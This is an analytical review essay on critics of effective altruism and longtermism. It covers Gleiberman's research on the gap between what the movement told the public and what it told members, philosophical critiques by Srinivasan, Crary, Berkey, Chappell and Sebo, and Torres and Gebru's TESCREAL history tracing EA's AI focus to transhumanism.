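# Mollie Gleiberman and other critics of effective altruism and longtermism

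## Gleiberman's study of what effective altruism tells outsiders and members

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and also the movement of people and organisations that grew up around it. The philosopher Peter Singer made its best-known argument in 1972. Nearly everyone would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined their shoes. Singer argued that if all people have equal moral worth, distance is no excuse for not helping, because aid organisations can use a modest donation to save a child in a poor country.

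Two groups began to act on that thought in 2007. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which ranks charities by the lives they save or improve per dollar. In Oxford, the philosophy student Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members later pledged at least a tenth of their income to fighting poverty. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, joined Ord in 2009, co-founded the careers service 80,000 Hours in 2011, and set up the Centre for Effective Altruism with Ord and two others in 2012. The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, came out of GiveWell and gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

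The movement also works on existential risk and AI safety, which look quite unlike distributing malaria nets. Existential risk ("x-risk" to members) is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI systems. Longtermism gives a reason to put both first. It holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live in the future. Some early writers on these subjects, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence.

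In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) argued that the movement's leaders had put AI safety and existential risk first from the beginning, while the public heard about poverty. She disagreed with the many journalists and academics who saw a change of course in 2022, when MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a case for longtermism. Gleiberman was then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, which issued the study as a peer-reviewed discussion paper. She calls the poverty material *public-facing EA*, a phrase she takes from the movement's own usage, and the aims of leaders, funders and the most committed members *core EA*.

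### Four years of reading

Gleiberman observed the movement online for four years without taking part. She did not open forum accounts, enter private channels or conduct interviews. The Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members before they speak to outsiders, and she expected them to be franker with each other than with her. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836, most of them written between 2006 and 2022. Of the texts she analysed, 1,197 came from three forums where members argue among themselves: 849 from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong (a site on rational thinking that Yudkowsky started) and 106 from Felicifia, a utilitarian board defunct since 2014. The other three quarters came from organisations' web pages, blogs, talks, tax filings, grant databases and similar sources.

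Gleiberman read texts closely for recurring themes. She used the Internet Archive to compare organisations' mission statements with earlier versions and to recover pages they had deleted. She traced funding through grant records, accounts and public registers.

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, shows how financial records can reveal what an organisation does not confirm. In October 2022 Gleiberman asked the Centre whether it had bought the house. Someone there asked why she wanted to know, and after she explained, she heard nothing more. She found the price, £14,854,000, in the land registry. Open Philanthropy had funded the purchase and renovation with a grant of $22,805,823. It added the grant to its public database only in February 2023, with a date of December 2021.

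By her count, EA organisations spent more than $44 million on properties for retreats, workshops and conferences. She also lists grants for members' personal assistants, therapy and living costs, and a $50,000 fellowship for teenagers. She contrasts this spending with the movement's earlier preaching, such as a 2012 essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander equated an $800 laptop with the death of one African child. The contrast is fair, and the property records are about the firmest evidence she has, since they don't depend on which quotations someone chose. But they are weak evidence of what anybody intended in 2011, and a list of purchases doesn't show what share of the movement's total spending they made up.

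### One vocabulary, two audiences

Gleiberman starts with the movement's language to explain how EA could mean poverty to some people and AI to others. The Centre defines EA as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. Hardly anyone objects, because each listener fills in what "benefit" means. She calls such words *glittering generalities*, a term from a 1939 study of propaganda, because they win approval before anyone asks what the speaker means.

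In *frame appropriation*, a speaker takes an established way of talking and redefines it from within, so as to say one thing while meaning a specific other thing. Gleiberman treats both devices as forms of what Michel Foucault called *tactical polyvalence*, the reuse of identical formulas for different and even contrary ends. Her example is the language of human rights. People invoke the protection of women and children to defend shelter for those fleeing a war, and also to defend the war.

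Speakers who use vague words can retreat when challenged, since they promised only to do good. Gleiberman is more interested in how the same words lead a newcomer from a position they already accept to a strange one, along what she calls a *credibility bridge*. The newcomer accepts that it is good to help others, then that one should help impartially and by calculation. Next comes expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction outweighs any number of malaria nets. Her mocking example of the end point is someone who becomes an investment banker to pay for AI students' personal assistants, so that humanity will colonise the galaxy. Because the vocabulary stays the same, accepting one step makes the next more believable. Gleiberman calls this indoctrination, but every argument starts from what the listener already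 accepts. To support the charge, one would have to show that somebody hid a step or discouraged people from testing it.

Gleiberman links what outsiders are told to what members are told through the *funnel model*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism borrowed from marketing. A wide audience narrows through followers, participants and contributors to a small core, with people dropping out along the way. At first the Centre aimed its outreach at the top of the funnel, with popular books, talks and columns. From about 2017 it concentrated on bringing a few promising people all the way through, and by 2021 Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was writing that the top would need to grow again. Gleiberman places poverty at the top of the funnel and AI at the narrow end. In the passages she quotes from the Centre, however, the stages are defined by commitment and understanding, not by cause.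 The match between stage and cause comes from her and from the report on a 2017 survey of members, which described poverty as the easiest cause for newcomers to relate to.

Gleiberman sets out the double meanings in a table. To newcomers, for example, "impartiality" means that all people matter wherever they were born, so poor people in distant countries, such as children with malaria, come first. In the core, it means that all people matter whenever they are born, so future generations, who may vastly outnumber the living, come first.

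This may be a single meaning with extra premises rather than a double meaning. Someone who thinks birthplace is irrelevant hasn't yet agreed that date of birth is too, or that anyone alive can do much for people a million years away, but a speaker can put both points to them openly. Some people in the movement have answered Gleiberman along these lines. They say the instruction to do the most good with limited resources is so broad that it leads to global health if you doubt that anyone can steer the far future, and to AI safety if you think someone can. On this view, the ambiguity is inherent in the idea, so nobody had to engineer it. *Buying Good*, an essay on the EA Forum, treats the openness of "good" and "effective" as deliberate and blames it for "ideological drift". That is close to the reverse of Gleiberman's history, in which the aims stayed the same and the presentation changed.

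The reply works less well for another word in the table, "evidence". In public-facing material, evidence means randomised trials, in which researchers assign a treatment at random and compare the results. In core EA it also covers expected-value estimates based on subjective probabilities, which are a different standard of proof. MacAskill told an interviewer in 2018 that the movement wants to do the most good and uses the evidence to do so. Five years earlier, Karnofsky had told GiveWell's board that he had "really never believed" evidence to be the only path to the most good.

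### What members told each other

Gleiberman relies on members' own words to argue that the gap was deliberate. In a June 2011 exchange on the forum Felicifia, a high-school student observed that 80,000 Hours, then called High Impact Careers, always seemed to talk about lives saved. A user called "utilitymonster", who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, approved, saying that the group should "talk about lives saved with their public face" while its most committed members learned of existential risk, and that it could move money to that cause later if a good enough opening came up. Utilitymonster remains anonymous. Gleiberman accepts the claim to be a leader, which seems reasonable, because Ord and MacAskill posted on the same forum and neither they nor the other leading members there ever questioned it.

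Yudkowsky was blunter, writing in 2013 that he thought the parts of EA unconnected with existential risk mattered only insofar as they eventually brought more people into "the actual plot". In 2015 he wrote that "xrisk cannot be the public face of EA", because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. That same year Alexander reported that even supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, agreed that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of Raising for Effective Giving, said that his organisation prioritised the long-term future, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

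Vollmer's remark is the most awkward for the movement because it is about how an organisation approached donors, whereas Yudkowsky and Alexander were giving advice. But nothing in it suggests that money given for poverty went to other causes.

All of them wrote in public. Alexander's recommendation to keep quiet appeared on a widely read blog, and Yudkowsky's line about the plot is in the comments on Ben Kuhn's *A critique of effective altruism* (2013). Kuhn, who organised a student group at Harvard, complained in the post that many effective altruists gave to GiveWell's top charities, all of them in global health, when work on existential risk and other causes might do more good. One reader told Yudkowsky that he had never justified his preoccupation. Another doubted that anyone could predict the far future well enough to act on it, and a third wondered whether better health in poor countries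 might itself reduce the danger of pandemics. Carl Shulman, whom Gleiberman counts among the movement's most influential thinkers, listed ways EA might do harm. The first was that a drive for short-term health gains might pull effort away from long-term work, which would be an odd worry if the global health cause existed only for show.

### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

Gleiberman combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. The claim that the founders cared about existential risk from the start is well supported for the Oxford founders. Ord was writing with Bostrom by 2004, and was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he came up with Giving What We Can, whose first logo Bostrom helped to create. Nick Beckstead, another founder of the Centre, won an essay prize from the same institute with an extract from his doctoral work on existential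 risk. MacAskill was writing approvingly of the cause on forums between 2010 and 2012, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2022 that the thought of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold.

Gleiberman traces the movement to both GiveWell and Giving What We Can, but "from its inception" fits only Giving What We Can. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that his views on AI were "very far from where I expected to end up", and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only around 2016. Several of Gleiberman's early examples also show only that people cared about a cause, not that they ranked it first.

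Members on every side of the quarrel agree that the public material stressed poverty, as MacAskill's columns for the news site Quartz, his book *Doing Good Better* and Singer's TED talk all did. But this emphasis doesn't show that other aims were hidden. Singer's 2015 introduction to EA has a final chapter on extinction and AI, and 80,000 Hours has put such risks at the top of its published list of problems since 2016. Gleiberman's own phrase is "hidden in plain sight", and she reads the recent change as greater openness about old aims. The openness, at least, is easy to confirm. 34th Street's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a magazine feature that opens at a revived University of Pennsylvania student club, presents its effective altruists as people determined to rescue humanity from AI.

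Several influential people plainly intended the gap between what effective altruism told outsiders and what it told members. It is harder to establish that this was a policy of the whole movement, because some of the people Gleiberman cites confirmed the practice but objected to it. The blogger Ozy Brennan urged members in 2017 to name whatever cause they thought best ("don't get complicated, don't get clever"), and complained that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's AI safety institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples. Jan Kulveit, who runs a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, wrote in 2018 that the movement's communication resembled, with some exaggeration, "a conspiracy or a church". He found the case for the far future sound but disliked how long newcomers had to search to find it.

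In 2019 EA Hub, a source of materials for local groups, published a guide that said it was easier to begin with poverty and animal welfare, but warned that mentioning only the uncontroversial causes "might be misleading" to someone who later went to an event and found it full of talk about AI. A simpler reading than Gleiberman's is that some leaders recommended reticence, newcomers complained of a bait-and-switch, and the advice changed. The guide could also be read as a better way of presenting the same ideas. But the quotations fit a history of changing advice at least as well as they fit a single strategy running from 2011 to 2022, even if that history is messier.

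Gleiberman's weakest claim is that the founders and core leaders considered poverty work "merely a first step in converting new recruits". Yudkowsky said nearly that of his own view, but he did not found GiveWell, Giving What We Can or the Centre, and she quotes no named founder of those three saying it. MacAskill did write in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and were often convinced later about existential risk. This describes the path people took, but leaves open whether the starting point had value of its own. The grantmaker Oliver Habryka wrote in 2021 that, if it weren't for implicit promises to the outside world, it would make sense to deprioritise nearly everything that was not longtermist. That is a harsh view of poverty work, but the reason it gives for continuing the work is an obligation to outsiders rather than recruitment.

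The recruits themselves disagree. A member called Jeremy, who was drawn in by GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, wrote in 2022 that he "never felt duped". But he stayed, and people who felt duped are more likely to have left. Gleiberman also quotes a former employee of an EA organisation who had heard colleagues say, with a wink, that poverty was how they got people in the door.

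Gleiberman writes that she has "no doubt" that everyone working under the banner of EA sincerely believes they are doing good. That is compatible with deliberate ambiguity, since a person can sincerely think that a misleading introduction serves a good end. She also grants that some deeply involved members know all about the turn to AI and still put present-day causes first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that poverty work is merely bait, unless such people somehow do not count, and her definitions tend to discount them. She holds that EA is essentially what its creators and the leaders of its main organisations say it is, and that those who joined for the sake of the poor are "grassroots effective altruists", half outside the movement's collective identity. Under these definitions, members who disagree with the leaders can provide little evidence against her account.

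Sebo (2024), a philosopher writing in a Georgetown law and policy journal, examined a related charge without discussing recruitment. He asked whether EA is *esoteric*, the philosophers' word for an ethic whose followers may do better not to teach it openly, and tentatively answered that it is "partly esoteric". He argued that doing the most good requires thinking indirectly, using the ultimate aim to select nearer ones. If he is right, what effective altruists ultimately want would differ somewhat from what they talk about day to day, even if they were not trying to recruit anyone. Sebo added that the question is empirical and that he could not fully answer it.

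With 4,836 texts, Gleiberman could have reported how many introductions to EA mentioned AI in each year, or how many members recommended keeping quiet and how many objected, but she gives no such counts. Instead, she selects quotations from forum material in which she gave preference to leaders and core members, posts that moderators recommended, and debates about outreach. Debates about outreach will include many people who worry about appearances. To her credit, she calls the paper descriptive, quotes at length and supplies links so that anyone can check the context. The quotations establish that the practice existed and that influential people defended it, but not how common it was.

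They are also hard to reconcile with her picture of a "tightly coordinated and hierarchical" movement, because much of her best evidence is members contradicting one another in public. She replies that every movement has quarrels, and that in this one the same inner circle keeps winning them because it controls organisations and grants. That may be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from her funding records, which she uses mostly to show how comfortably members live.

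She presented the paper as one chapter of a book-length study and deliberately left out what the AI safety agenda consists of and whose interests it serves. She covered the agenda's transhumanist background in a second paper. She also chose not to engage with existing academic criticism of EA because, she said, most of it addressed Singer's ideas about giving rather than the movement as it actually exists.

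## Philosophical and political arguments: Srinivasan and Crary

Two of the academic critics whom Gleiberman set aside are philosophers who object to effective altruism on principle. Amia Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015) reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. Alice Crary's *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), published in Radical Philosophy, attacked the whole programme. Both make what scholars call the *institutional critique*, the objection that EA treats the symptoms of injustice and leaves in place the institutions that cause it. They argue mostly from what the movement's authors and organisations say openly, so their objections could be right even if no leader had ever concealed anything.

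### The banker and the revolutionary

In his book, MacAskill teaches readers to compare good deeds by the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, one year of life in full health. In an example Srinivasan works through, antiretroviral drugs for a 40-year-old with AIDS bring 6.5 QALYs and curing a blind 20-year-old brings 30, so the cure does more good. Readers are then to ask what would have happened anyway. A doctor in a poor country might save the equivalent of 300 lives over a career, but someone else would probably have taken the job and saved most of them. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, could expect to save about 580 people who would otherwise have died.

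Halfway through MacAskill's book, Srinivasan was persuaded enough to set up a regular donation to a charity that gives cash to poor households. But she objected that his method has the individual donor make careful, piecemeal interventions while taking the world as it is, and that he never asks how debt, trade, war and the exploitation of labour produced the misery. She granted that nothing in principle stops an effective altruist from backing a revolution. MacAskill had even valued an Oxford student's attempt to enter Parliament at £8 million. But valuing a career as an anti-capitalist revolutionary would require estimating the value and probability of a society unlike any that exists. Srinivasan thought that with figures this uncertain, people fall back on common sense and the method adds little.

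Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replied that no version of the critique is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If the evidence favours reform, he argued, effective altruists should work for reform. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argued that if the total evidence makes systemic change a better bet than the safer alternatives, EA principles recommend it, and if it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for preferring it. He answered Srinivasan's question about the revolutionary by arguing that someone who cannot even roughly estimate what a revolution would achieve has little reason to join one, and still less reason to pass up saving a life for it.

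These replies defend effective altruism's principles better than they defend how people apply them. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, proposed a narrower critique. Chappell reads it as saying that effective altruists are biased against the possibility that some causes have increasing returns. A political campaign may achieve nothing until it is large and then achieve a great deal, so a donor who asks what the next dollar will do may never start. Chappell calls this an ordinary disagreement about facts and expects that large funders would pay for such a campaign if shown compelling evidence. Open Philanthropy's work on American policy, which Berkey mentions, lends some support to that expectation, though such work is far from revolution.

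Berkey also told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that a doctor should treat a wounded soldier instead of only protesting against the war. The comparison works if treating the soldier does not prolong the war, but the critics doubt that charity is harmless in this way. In a footnote to his paper, Berkey makes the better argument that respect for today's poor can't require donors to put global reform first, because reform takes so long that it would mostly help other people.

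### Ten to the fifty-second power

Srinivasan was more worried that the arithmetic could tell people what they wanted to hear. In the summer of 2015 effective altruists held a conference at Google's headquarters in California, where, according to the journalist Dylan Matthews, talk of existential risk dominated much of the programme. Bostrom had estimated that 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future, if humanity mastered interstellar travel and learned to upload minds to computers. Suppose that his estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that some project would cut the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is

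10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives.

Srinivasan put this at a hundred billion times the value of saving a billion people now. The figures work out to 10<sup>21</sup> times, so she understated her case. Even if the project is doubtful, no cause that helps living people can match that value.

Srinivasan noted that effective altruists most liked to discuss the risk of a takeover by artificial intelligence, that their favoured remedy was more money for AI research, and that Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who had all made fortunes in technology, were funding work on existential risk. "Who doesn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance?" she asked. The appeal of that belief is a reason to recheck the calculations, but it doesn't make the conclusion false. Chappell dismisses objections to longtermism that rest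 on who supports it. He also cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risks is probably worth the cost even if one counts only people already alive. If they are right, the case doesn't depend on Bostrom's number, but it does require evidence that the risks are not minuscule.

The long odds also complicate the institutional critique, because people who fund work on preventing human extinction don't insist on quick, measurable results. Berkey concluded that they should also be open to political efforts with long odds, and that most of them are. He asked the critics why political reform should take priority over both bed nets and the prevention of extinction. Six years before Gleiberman's paper, Berkey, a defender of effective altruism, also conceded that the movement's public outreach tended to give a different impression of its attitude to long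 odds.

The critics can reverse Berkey's comparison and ask why a movement so willing to bet on AI has bet so little on changing society. Srinivasan would answer that EA's supporters are comfortable with the world as it is. That is a guess about their motives, and her review has too little evidence to settle it. Effective altruists nonetheless took the review seriously. A post on the EA Forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, called it some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the movement in some time and said she had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing.

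### Crary's animal charities

Crary tests the institutional critique on Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-affiliated organisation that rates charities for donors. Of the nine groups given one of its top two ratings for 2019, at least eight worked on farmed animals. Six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two concentrated on changing the system. The evaluator noted that people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, and said it had more confidence in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term change. Critics call this preference *measurability bias*.

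Crary argues that the ratings matter because the raters act as "king-makers". Money goes to the groups they favour, while others lose funding or change their missions to fit the metrics. She thinks the losers include animal sanctuaries, activists in poorer countries who oppose the spread of factory farms, and vegan groups in Black and Brown neighbourhoods of the United States that work through churches and local markets.

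Crary counts the ratings but gives no figures for the lost funding, and says that advocates often keep quiet for fear of offending donors. *Alice Crary’s philosophical-institutional critique of EA*, a committed effective altruist's summary of one of her talks, likewise traces the claim of damage to reports from people in the charity sector. Some of them contributed to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), which Crary edited with Carol J. Adams and Lori Gruen, with a foreword by Srinivasan. Two contributors, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, explain that campaigns for meat substitutes will probably change little in poor American neighbourhoods or outside Brazil's cities, because people there can't afford the products or find them in nearby shops.

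That is useful evidence, and a rating based on average results could easily miss it. In *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a GiveWell donor who has also written against longtermism praised these two chapters but found the book repetitive, with many contributors raising the same worries too briefly. The reviewer also rejected a stronger claim, which some contributors hint at, that belonging to a community makes evidence of effectiveness less necessary. Even people harmed by a social system may not be able to see what causes what within it.

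Crary concedes that better conditions can lessen the pain of many animals and might even hasten the end of factory farming, but they might also help it survive. The 2023 volume's editors wrote that EA supports some of the structures that cause suffering and so undermines its own aim. Chappell replied that this conclusion does not follow, because even democracy causes some suffering, and a bad institution may be too costly or too risky to replace. Critics therefore have to show that complicity does more harm than good overall, which he says they never try to do. Crary's account of factory farming does not settle that question. But the evaluators' case is also incomplete, since difficulty in measuring an effect is no evidence that the effect is small.

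### Against "the most good"

Crary accepts that effective altruists can answer the institutional critique, up to a point, by widening what they count. Her larger argument is meant to block that answer:

1. To rank every action by how much good it does, a person has to judge from a detached, neutral standpoint, which the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe".
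2. Nobody can see what matters from there. Values are real features of the world, but one needs particular sensitivities to recognise them. Crary takes this view from a group of women who studied philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War, among them Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch.
3. An action is right when it responds justly to its circumstances. Sometimes that means improving people's welfare, and sometimes it means something else, such as giving them what they are owed.
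4. When the circumstances call for something else, a person who does it has not brought about a worse result. Welfare is one aim within morality and can't serve as an outside standard for marking the action down. There is then no single scale on which anyone could do "the most good".
5. Social life consists of actions and practices that people can understand only by using such values. Someone who insists on judging neutrally therefore can't properly assess an attempt to change society.

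The last step connects the philosophical objection to the institutional one. If it holds, better metrics would not be enough to correct the evaluators' preference for cage-size reforms over social movements.

Srinivasan uses Sidgwick's phrase too, but mainly to defend personal ties. MacAskill had hugged women being treated at a hospital in Addis Ababa, but later declined to favour the charity that supports it because he thought it arbitrary that he had met those women and not others. Srinivasan replied that which friends and family we have is equally arbitrary, and that we console a grieving friend because she is our friend. Effective altruists tend to regard this as self-indulgence. Crary says they have misunderstood the objection, which she takes to be that neutrality hides moral facts.

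The reviewer of the 2023 volume offered a compromise on personal ties, in which you count your neighbours' welfare far more heavily than a stranger's but still donate to buy bed nets, because the difference in benefit is so large. Five years in a British nursing home costs about £200,000, which by effective altruists' estimates would prevent the deaths of fifty children. This is a good answer to Srinivasan, but it won't satisfy Crary, because the reviewer still compares everything on a single scale. Chappell's dilemma has the same weakness against her, because in asking whether systemic change is the "better bet" he assumes the comparison that she says makes no sense.

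Without the scale, a donor with $1,000 must still choose between a sanctuary and a campaign for hens, and Crary says little about how a suitably sensitive person would decide, or what two such people should do if they disagreed. Her charge that EA helps to perpetuate suffering is also a claim about consequences, so she can't object when Chappell asks for the evidence.

### The movement as it exists

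Gleiberman's complaint that academic critics miss "the actually-existing EA movement" covers Srinivasan, Crary and Berkey, whom she lists among scholars who have debated "systemic change". But in a footnote, Gleiberman names Srinivasan as one of the exceptions for noticing the movement's links to the technology sector and transhumanism. Srinivasan deserves the exception, because she described the turn to AI seven years before newspapers treated it as news.

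The complaint is partly fair to Crary. She presents EA as a programme for "rationalising charitable giving", and her argument leaves out longtermism and AI risk, although she names Open Philanthropy, which had made AI safety a priority five years earlier. The omission weakens her case, because measurability bias poorly describes people who fund research on a catastrophe that has never happened. But she does write about how the movement works in practice, including Animal Charity Evaluators, whose ratings affect other charities. Gleiberman puts factory farming aside "for simplicity" and doesn't examine the organisation.

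When they discuss the real movement, Gleiberman is concerned with what its leaders and funders are aiming at, and Crary with what its organisations do to everyone else. In her foreword to the 2023 volume, Srinivasan sided with Crary, writing that political critique should also consider a movement's effects on the world and whom it empowers or silences. Chappell separates the idea from the movement as sharply as Gleiberman does, but focuses on the idea. He considers the sociology of EA of limited philosophical interest and asks only whether some version of the project is worth pursuing.

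Some recent academic criticism still fits Gleiberman's description. In *Effective altruism in global health*, Celie, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) say EA has found global health especially promising. Like Crary, they object to its impartial vantage point and its preference for quantifiable results, and they add that it may deny the communities it serves a say in what counts as knowledge. Koch and Klop, in *Effective altruism’s blind spot*, write about EA's influence on global health and development. Klop sits on the board of EA Netherlands, so the emphasis on global health doesn't come only from outsiders.

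There is nothing wrong with criticising EA's health work in a journal of global health. By Chappell's account, Open Philanthropy passed $350 million to GiveWell in 2022 alone, which suggests that the health work is a real part of the movement. But it would be a mistake to treat it as the whole movement, and other scholars avoid doing so. In an interview for *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, one donor to malaria charities doubted the expected values behind longtermism because "they are kind of like magic numbers". Srinivasan had made a similar point a decade earlier.

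### When an ethic is better kept quiet

Critics have long charged that utilitarianism is esoteric, meaning that it would be better not to teach it openly. Many utilitarians are untroubled, because a moral theory could be true even if the world would go better with nobody believing it. Sebo doubts that effective altruists can give the same reply, since the point of a practical project is for people to carry it out.

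Sebo considers three ways in which EA might be esoteric. Its members might have to pursue their ultimate aim so indirectly that it almost disappeared, like stargazers who call themselves a string theory club because string theory underlies astronomy. They might have to deceive others, if most people who tried to do the most good would miscalculate and violate rights. Or they might have to deceive themselves, if nobody could be trusted with the idea. Sebo suspects that EA requires a moderate amount of all three and that moderate amounts are fairly harmless. Systematic deception would be more harmful, because it is hard to maintain, slows a movement's growth and usually comes out.

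On longtermism, Sebo comes close to defending the practice that Gleiberman criticises. He thinks it is clearly good to tell people to prioritise malaria. But he suggests that longtermism's supporters should perhaps manage it carefully because, even if it is correct, it could help someone excuse definite harm to people now for a possible benefit to far more people later. Poverty relief would then be promoted openly and longtermism more cautiously, much as in Gleiberman's account. Sebo worries that the idea might be dangerous, though, whereas the members she quotes mostly worried that it would sound strange or be hard to raise money for.

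Chappell is stricter about honesty, though he is writing about the critics. He argues for a strong presumption in favour of truth and transparency, and suspects that those who denounce EA for its political effects want a "noble lie" that would suppress sound principles. He adds that their denunciations have very likely led to many children's deaths, but he supports this only with evidence of what a donation achieves, not evidence that the critics have discouraged anyone from donating. His presumption would apply equally to effective altruists who wanted to keep quiet about AI. Sebo recommends that longtermists promote the idea only when they can also explain the importance of rights and virtue, which is much more open than what Yudkowsky advised.

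## Histories of ideas: Torres, Gebru and Gleiberman's second paper

Srinivasan and Crary criticized effective altruism as it was when they wrote. Émile P. Torres and Timnit Gebru, and Gleiberman in a second paper, *Effective Altruism: Doing transhumanism better* (2023), asked where its interest in AI and the far future had come from. All three traced that interest to transhumanism, but they give different accounts of how transhumanism led to it.

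### Seven names for one bundle

Torres is a philosopher who has written a history of the idea of human extinction. In an interview with Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Torres recalled encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s and being very critical of it at first. Torres then took part in the movement for about a decade. As late as 2019, Torres was one of fourteen authors of a paper on the long-term trajectories of human civilisation, which Gleiberman cites as an example of how effective altruists use the word "civilisation".

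By 2023, Torres was calling the movement destructive and dangerous in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres argued that if trillions of people might live in the future, a longtermist must think extinction would be bad mainly because those people would never be born, and much less because the 8 billion people now alive would die. Bostrom once described catastrophes that leave humanity's long-term prospects intact as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres asked what could be off limits to someone protecting a paradise of that size. As an example, Torres cited Yudkowsky, who was asked how many people may die to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky replied that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then there would be "still a chance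 of reaching the stars someday".

Gebru, a computer scientist who works on the harms of AI, and Torres published *The TESCREAL bundle* in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym lists seven ideologies in rough order of appearance. Transhumanism comes first, and Torres regards the next three as versions of it. Extropianism was the organised transhumanism of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect a moment when technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, advances beyond human comprehension. Cosmists look forward to merging with machines and re-engineering space and time. Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky's site LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. The last two ideologies are effective altruism and longtermism.

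*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives Gebru and Torres's reasons for treating the seven ideologies as one. The ideologies share an ancestry and many members, and their followers expect technology to bring either utopia or doom. Gebru and Torres also find discriminatory attitudes throughout, including a preoccupation with IQ, and they note that sympathetic billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars.

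In the Truthdig article, Torres compares the ideologies to towns that have sprawled into each other, and defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of them. This definition is easy to meet, because if three of the seven are versions of transhumanism and longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a person who holds one of these views can hardly avoid a link to a second.

The charge of eugenics rests on a history in two waves. Francis Galton started the first, and its followers tried to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having them. The second began in the 1990s, when advances in genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two, since the early transhumanist Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

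Torres (2023), in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, also described coming across a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a graduate student, claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised after the email became public, but Torres objects that he apologised for a racial slur and did not withdraw the claim. Bostrom had also listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intellectually talented people would keep having more children than others.

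Gebru and Torres blame the race for AGI for several present harms. Companies build systems meant to do anything, and nobody can design adequate tests for a product with no defined use. The models consume enormous resources, which harms marginalised groups most. When companies describe software as if it were human, they find it easier to avoid responsibility for exploiting workers and deceiving users. And by treating AGI as a safety problem, they can pose as humanity's guardians while selling unsafe products. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead, such as a program that transcribes speech, which an engineer can check against recordings.

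This is the most useful argument in the paper, and it doesn't need the history. Untestable systems would be just as unsafe if Huxley had never joined the Eugenics Society. The history matters more to the claim that these ideologies are the root cause of the race. Torres states that claim outright in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, while granting that Microsoft and Google also want profits. Tallinn was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, and Musk and Thiel helped to start OpenAI. This is evidence that the ideologies had influence, but it doesn't show that companies would have stayed out of the race without these believers.

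### Transhumanism as a charity

Gleiberman's second paper appeared in the same month as her first. It had a lighter review, by the chair of her institute's research commission, whereas two anonymous reviewers had read the first. She also makes a bolder claim in it, that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism.

Gleiberman's history starts with the Extropians, libertarians who were often hostile to government. By the late 1990s they had become a liability to colleagues who wanted academics and policymakers to take transhumanism seriously. In a 2002 strategy document, the transhumanist James Hughes urged the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and fairly shared. Gleiberman calls the result *transhumanitarianism*, the presentation of transhumanist goals as a humanitarian mission to save lives.

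Advocates of the life-saving form of transhumanitarianism promised that the technologies themselves would rescue people. The Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, asked donors in 2002 whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else. In 2006 the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey pointed out that more than 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young, and concluded that curing ageing would save more lives than any other work. He argued that it would add more healthy years than even feeding the starving would. These are good finds, since they show de Grey comparing causes by how much life they would save a year before GiveWell opened.

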